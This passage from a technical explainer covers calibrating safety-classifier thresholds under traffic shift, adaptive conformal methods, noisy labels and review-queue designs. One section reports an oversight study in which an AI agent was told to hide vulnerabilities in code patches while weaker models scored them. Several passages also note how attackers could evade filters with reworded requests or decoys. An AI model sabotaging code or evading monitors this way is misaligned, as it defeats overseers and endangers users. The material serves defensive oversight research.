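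Bista and colleagues studied this kind of shift by calibrating their email filters on legitimate emails from one public collection and testing them on legitimate emails from another. With a 1% limit, BERT's false-alarm rate was 2.1% when they calibrated it on Enron emails and tested it on the SpamAssassin collection. GPT-4o's rate was 1.7% when they calibrated it on SpamAssassin and tested it on Enron, possibly because its scores were coarse. Claude stayed within the limit in both directions, at 0.6% and 0.8%.

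Giving recent items more weight in the calibration set reduces the distance. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a version of the bound in which each old item's distance from the new one counts in proportion to its weight. It suggests weights that shrink by a constant factor with age. If each item counts for 0.1% less than the next newer one, half the total weight falls on the latest 700 or so. This weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which makes the threshold less certain.

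Recalibration has drawbacks too, so an operator may want to recalibrate only when traffic has changed. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies controls on AI agents' tool calls, found that violations under frozen thresholds rose with the measured size of the shift. It recommends keeping the old threshold while the shift is small.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor that looks for shifts without labels. The monitor measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of recent scores and of a reference sample. With a window of 100 scores, it detected 86.8% of shifts, after about 40 items on average. But most of the shifted streams replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, a far bigger change than most operators will face. False alarms also became 5.4 times as common on varied traffic unless Leong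 recalibrated the monitor.

In the running example, detecting a gap of size *g* at the usual 5% significance level takes roughly (1.36/*g*)² items. The toxin questions create a gap of 0.034, which takes about 1,600 items to detect. The reworded attacks affect only a thousandth of traffic and create a gap of 0.0002, which takes about 48 million items, or 48 days of traffic.

### Thresholds that move after each error

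An adaptive threshold responds to errors directly, so it doesn't need a model of how traffic is changing. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the best-known method. They adjust the error level from which they calculate the threshold, but the same correction can be applied to the threshold itself. For a miss cap *m*, the operator updates it after each harmful item:

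new threshold = old threshold + η × (*m* − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the filter missed the item and 0 if it caught it, and η is the step size. With a 5% cap, a miss lowers the threshold by 0.95η and a catch raises it by 0.05η. One miss therefore cancels 19 catches, and the threshold stops drifting when one harmful item in 20 gets through.

If all scores lie in a range of width *B*, the miss rate over *T* harmful items satisfies

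|miss rate − *m*| ≤ (*B* + η) / (η*T*).

This follows from adding up the updates, which move the threshold by η × (*mT* − misses) in total. The threshold can't go more than one step outside the range of scores. Below the lowest score, the filter catches everything, so the next update raises the threshold. Above the highest score, it misses everything, so the next update lowers the threshold. The total movement is therefore at most *B* + η. The argument holds for any traffic, including traffic chosen by an attacker.

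With a range of 10 and a step size of 0.1, the miss rate is guaranteed to be within about 10 percentage points of the target after 1,000 harmful items, and within 1 point after 10,000. The operator needs a label for every harmful item, including those the filter missed. If the labels come only from reviewing flagged items, the operator sees only the harmful items the filter caught, so the threshold keeps rising.

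Random audits can supply the missing labels, but each label has to represent many items. In the stratified audit described earlier, a miss found just below the threshold represents 147 items. With a step size of 0.1, that one miss would lower the threshold by 14 points, more than the whole range of scores. The operator would need a far smaller step size, which would make the threshold adapt far more slowly.

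False alarms are much easier to track. Reviewers label the flagged items, and the operator can count every unflagged item as harmless with little error, since only about 260 in 990,000 are harmful. With a 1% cap and a step size of 0.01, the threshold would adjust to the flood of toxin questions within an hour if reviewers labeled promptly. It would settle at about 2.95, where the filter catches 52% of harm.

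A larger step adapts faster but makes the threshold less steady. In ordinary traffic, a step of 0.1 would typically move the false-alarm rate between about 0.7% and 1.4%, and a step of 0.01 between 0.9% and 1.1%. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that some of this instability is unavoidable. Even with a perfect fixed threshold, the daily number of false alarms would typically differ from 9,990 by about 100 by chance. A rule that forces the long-run count closer to its target than chance allows has to keep moving the threshold away from the right value. Looser control, which lets the error count drift by about the square root of the number of items, avoids this extra movement.

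The long-run guarantee also allows periods with high error rates. A filter that misses nothing for 19 days and everything on the twentieth has a 5% miss rate if the number of attacks is the same each day. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, prove that a similar rule meets its long-run target however it weights past data, so meeting the target doesn't show that the weights are sensible. The error rate just after a shift is a better measure for comparing adaptive methods. On that measure, their scheme, which gives more weight to past prompts similar to the current one, did about as well as using a window of recent data.

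### Conformal decision theory

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same update to any setting that makes a system more or less cautious, such as how far a robot keeps from pedestrians. Their guarantee requires the system to be "eventually safe". There must be a setting cautious enough that, if the system stays there for *K* steps, its average loss is within the target. If λ₁ is the starting setting and λ_safe the safe one, the average loss after *t* steps is at most

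target + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + *K*) / *t*.

A filter that blocks what it flags meets the condition, because it can block everything. A filter that sends its flags to a team that can review only 10,000 may not meet it. In the running example, no threshold brings the miss rate below 26% under that quota, so with a 5% target the update would keep lowering the threshold and the team would leave the extra flags unread.

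In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) tested the method on 300 real software issues. For each issue, an AI agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, the researchers told it to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten calls to a weaker model scored each patch, and the system penalised patches whose scores differed from those of the low-effort patch, which was always safe. After each choice, the penalty rose if the chosen patch was vulnerable and fell if it wasn't.

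| Target for vulnerable patches | Vulnerable patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the low-effort patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always choose the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system tracks its targets well, but the update would push it towards them even with poor overseers, so the number of issues solved is a better measure of the overseers. An operator who chose the most thorough patch at random 9% of the time, and the low-effort patch otherwise, would also deploy vulnerable patches in 5% of cases and would solve about 13.5% of issues. With the overseers, the system solves two or three more issues than that, a gain of less than one percentage point.

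In a text adventure game with ethical choices, agents with target violation rates of 5%, 10% and 15% had actual rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for an unconstrained agent. At the 15% target, the agent earned as much reward as the unconstrained one. In both tests, the system learned immediately whether each choice was harmful. Overman and Bayati note that in practice labels are often sparse or come from a fallible judge, and that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

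### Late, missing and false labels

Late labels do little harm over a long period, but missing labels are worse. Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to *D* steps adds at most *D*/(*t* + 1) to their bound. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) studies an operator who can follow only *K* pending cases at a time and loses the rest. The method follows a random selection of cases and gives each label it receives more weight to make up for the lost ones. The error still shrinks to zero, but more slowly. To match the usual speed, the operator has to follow a number of cases that grows only with the logarithm of *T*/*D*, where *T* is the number of items and *D* is the longest delay. For a million items and delays of up to 1,000 steps, that logarithm is about 7.

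The method of Skalse and colleagues needs labels only for items that the filter hands over to an expert. Over a million items, it would hand over a random 1%, or 10,000, which would use the entire quota in the running example. Its guarantee is about the share of all items whose true label is among those the filter considers possible. With 32 candidate thresholds, that share could fall short of the target by 4.7 percentage points on average. The guarantee therefore gives no protection when harm is rare, because missing every harmful item would lower that share by only 0.1 points.

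False labels move the threshold to the wrong place. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) shows that the bias grows with the imbalance between errors reported as successes and successes reported as errors. Random mistakes don't cancel out, because successes far outnumber errors and so more of them are mislabeled. With a 5% miss cap and 2% of labels flipped at random, the threshold settles where the true miss rate is 3.1%, and flags rise from 88,550 to about 128,500 a day. If 5% of labels are flipped, false reports of misses are enough to reach the cap on their own, and the threshold falls until the filter flags everything.

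### Rules for an overflowing queue

No single threshold keeps both limits through every change, so an operator can decide in advance what happens when the queue overflows. The table compares several designs in two emergencies. In the surge, harmful items rise to 20,000 a day. In the flood, the 50,000 toxin questions arrive and harmful items stay at 1,000. In both, reviewers read the highest-scoring items first and recognise every harmful item they read.

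| Design | Harm stopped in the surge | Harm stopped in the flood | Harmless items blocked unread, surge | Harmless items blocked unread, flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of 10,000 | 45% | 51% | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold of 2.33, unread flags go through | 45% | 51% | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold of 2.33, unread flags stay blocked | 75% | 75% | 8,900 | 18,600 |
| Quota that doubles if over 20% of flags are harmful | 69% | 51% | 0 | 0 |
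| Block above 3.80, review the next 10,000 | 58% | 55% | 70 | 1,870 |

An error-rate threshold with a capped queue works the same way as a quota if flagged items go through unread. If unread items stay blocked, the operator blocks about 1.5 harmless items unread for each additional harmful item stopped in the surge, and 77 in the flood. Pausing these items until the next day would be gentler on users than refusing them, but it only helps if the emergency is short.

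The expanding quota grows during the surge but not the flood, because 91% of flags in the surge are harmful, compared with 5% in the flood. It requires about 21 more reviewers at short notice. It also depends on reviewers recognising harm, and attackers could send harmless decoys to keep the harmful share of flags below 20%.

Separate thresholds for blocking and review save reviewers' time in the surge, when automatic blocks are nearly always right. In the flood, about 90% of those blocks affect harmless users. The operator could limit this by checking a sample of the blocks and raising the blocking threshold when too many are wrong.

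Social media platforms commonly use two thresholds. They remove posts that score above the upper one, keep posts that score below the lower one, and send the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng (2024) show in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that fixed thresholds work poorly when the number of posts or reviewers fluctuates. Under their rule, a post goes to review only if the expected loss from leaving the decision to the model exceeds the delay that reviewing it would cause for other posts. They estimate that delay from the number of posts of the same type already waiting.

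In the flood, the queue of toxin questions would grow, and the rule would send fewer of them to review without becoming stricter about admitting other types. A surge of one kind of attack would fill its own queue first, and the model would decide the remaining cases by whether posts of that type are harmful on average. This works if most of them are harmful. But an attacker could hide a few harmful requests among harmless toxin questions, and the model would let most of them through without review.
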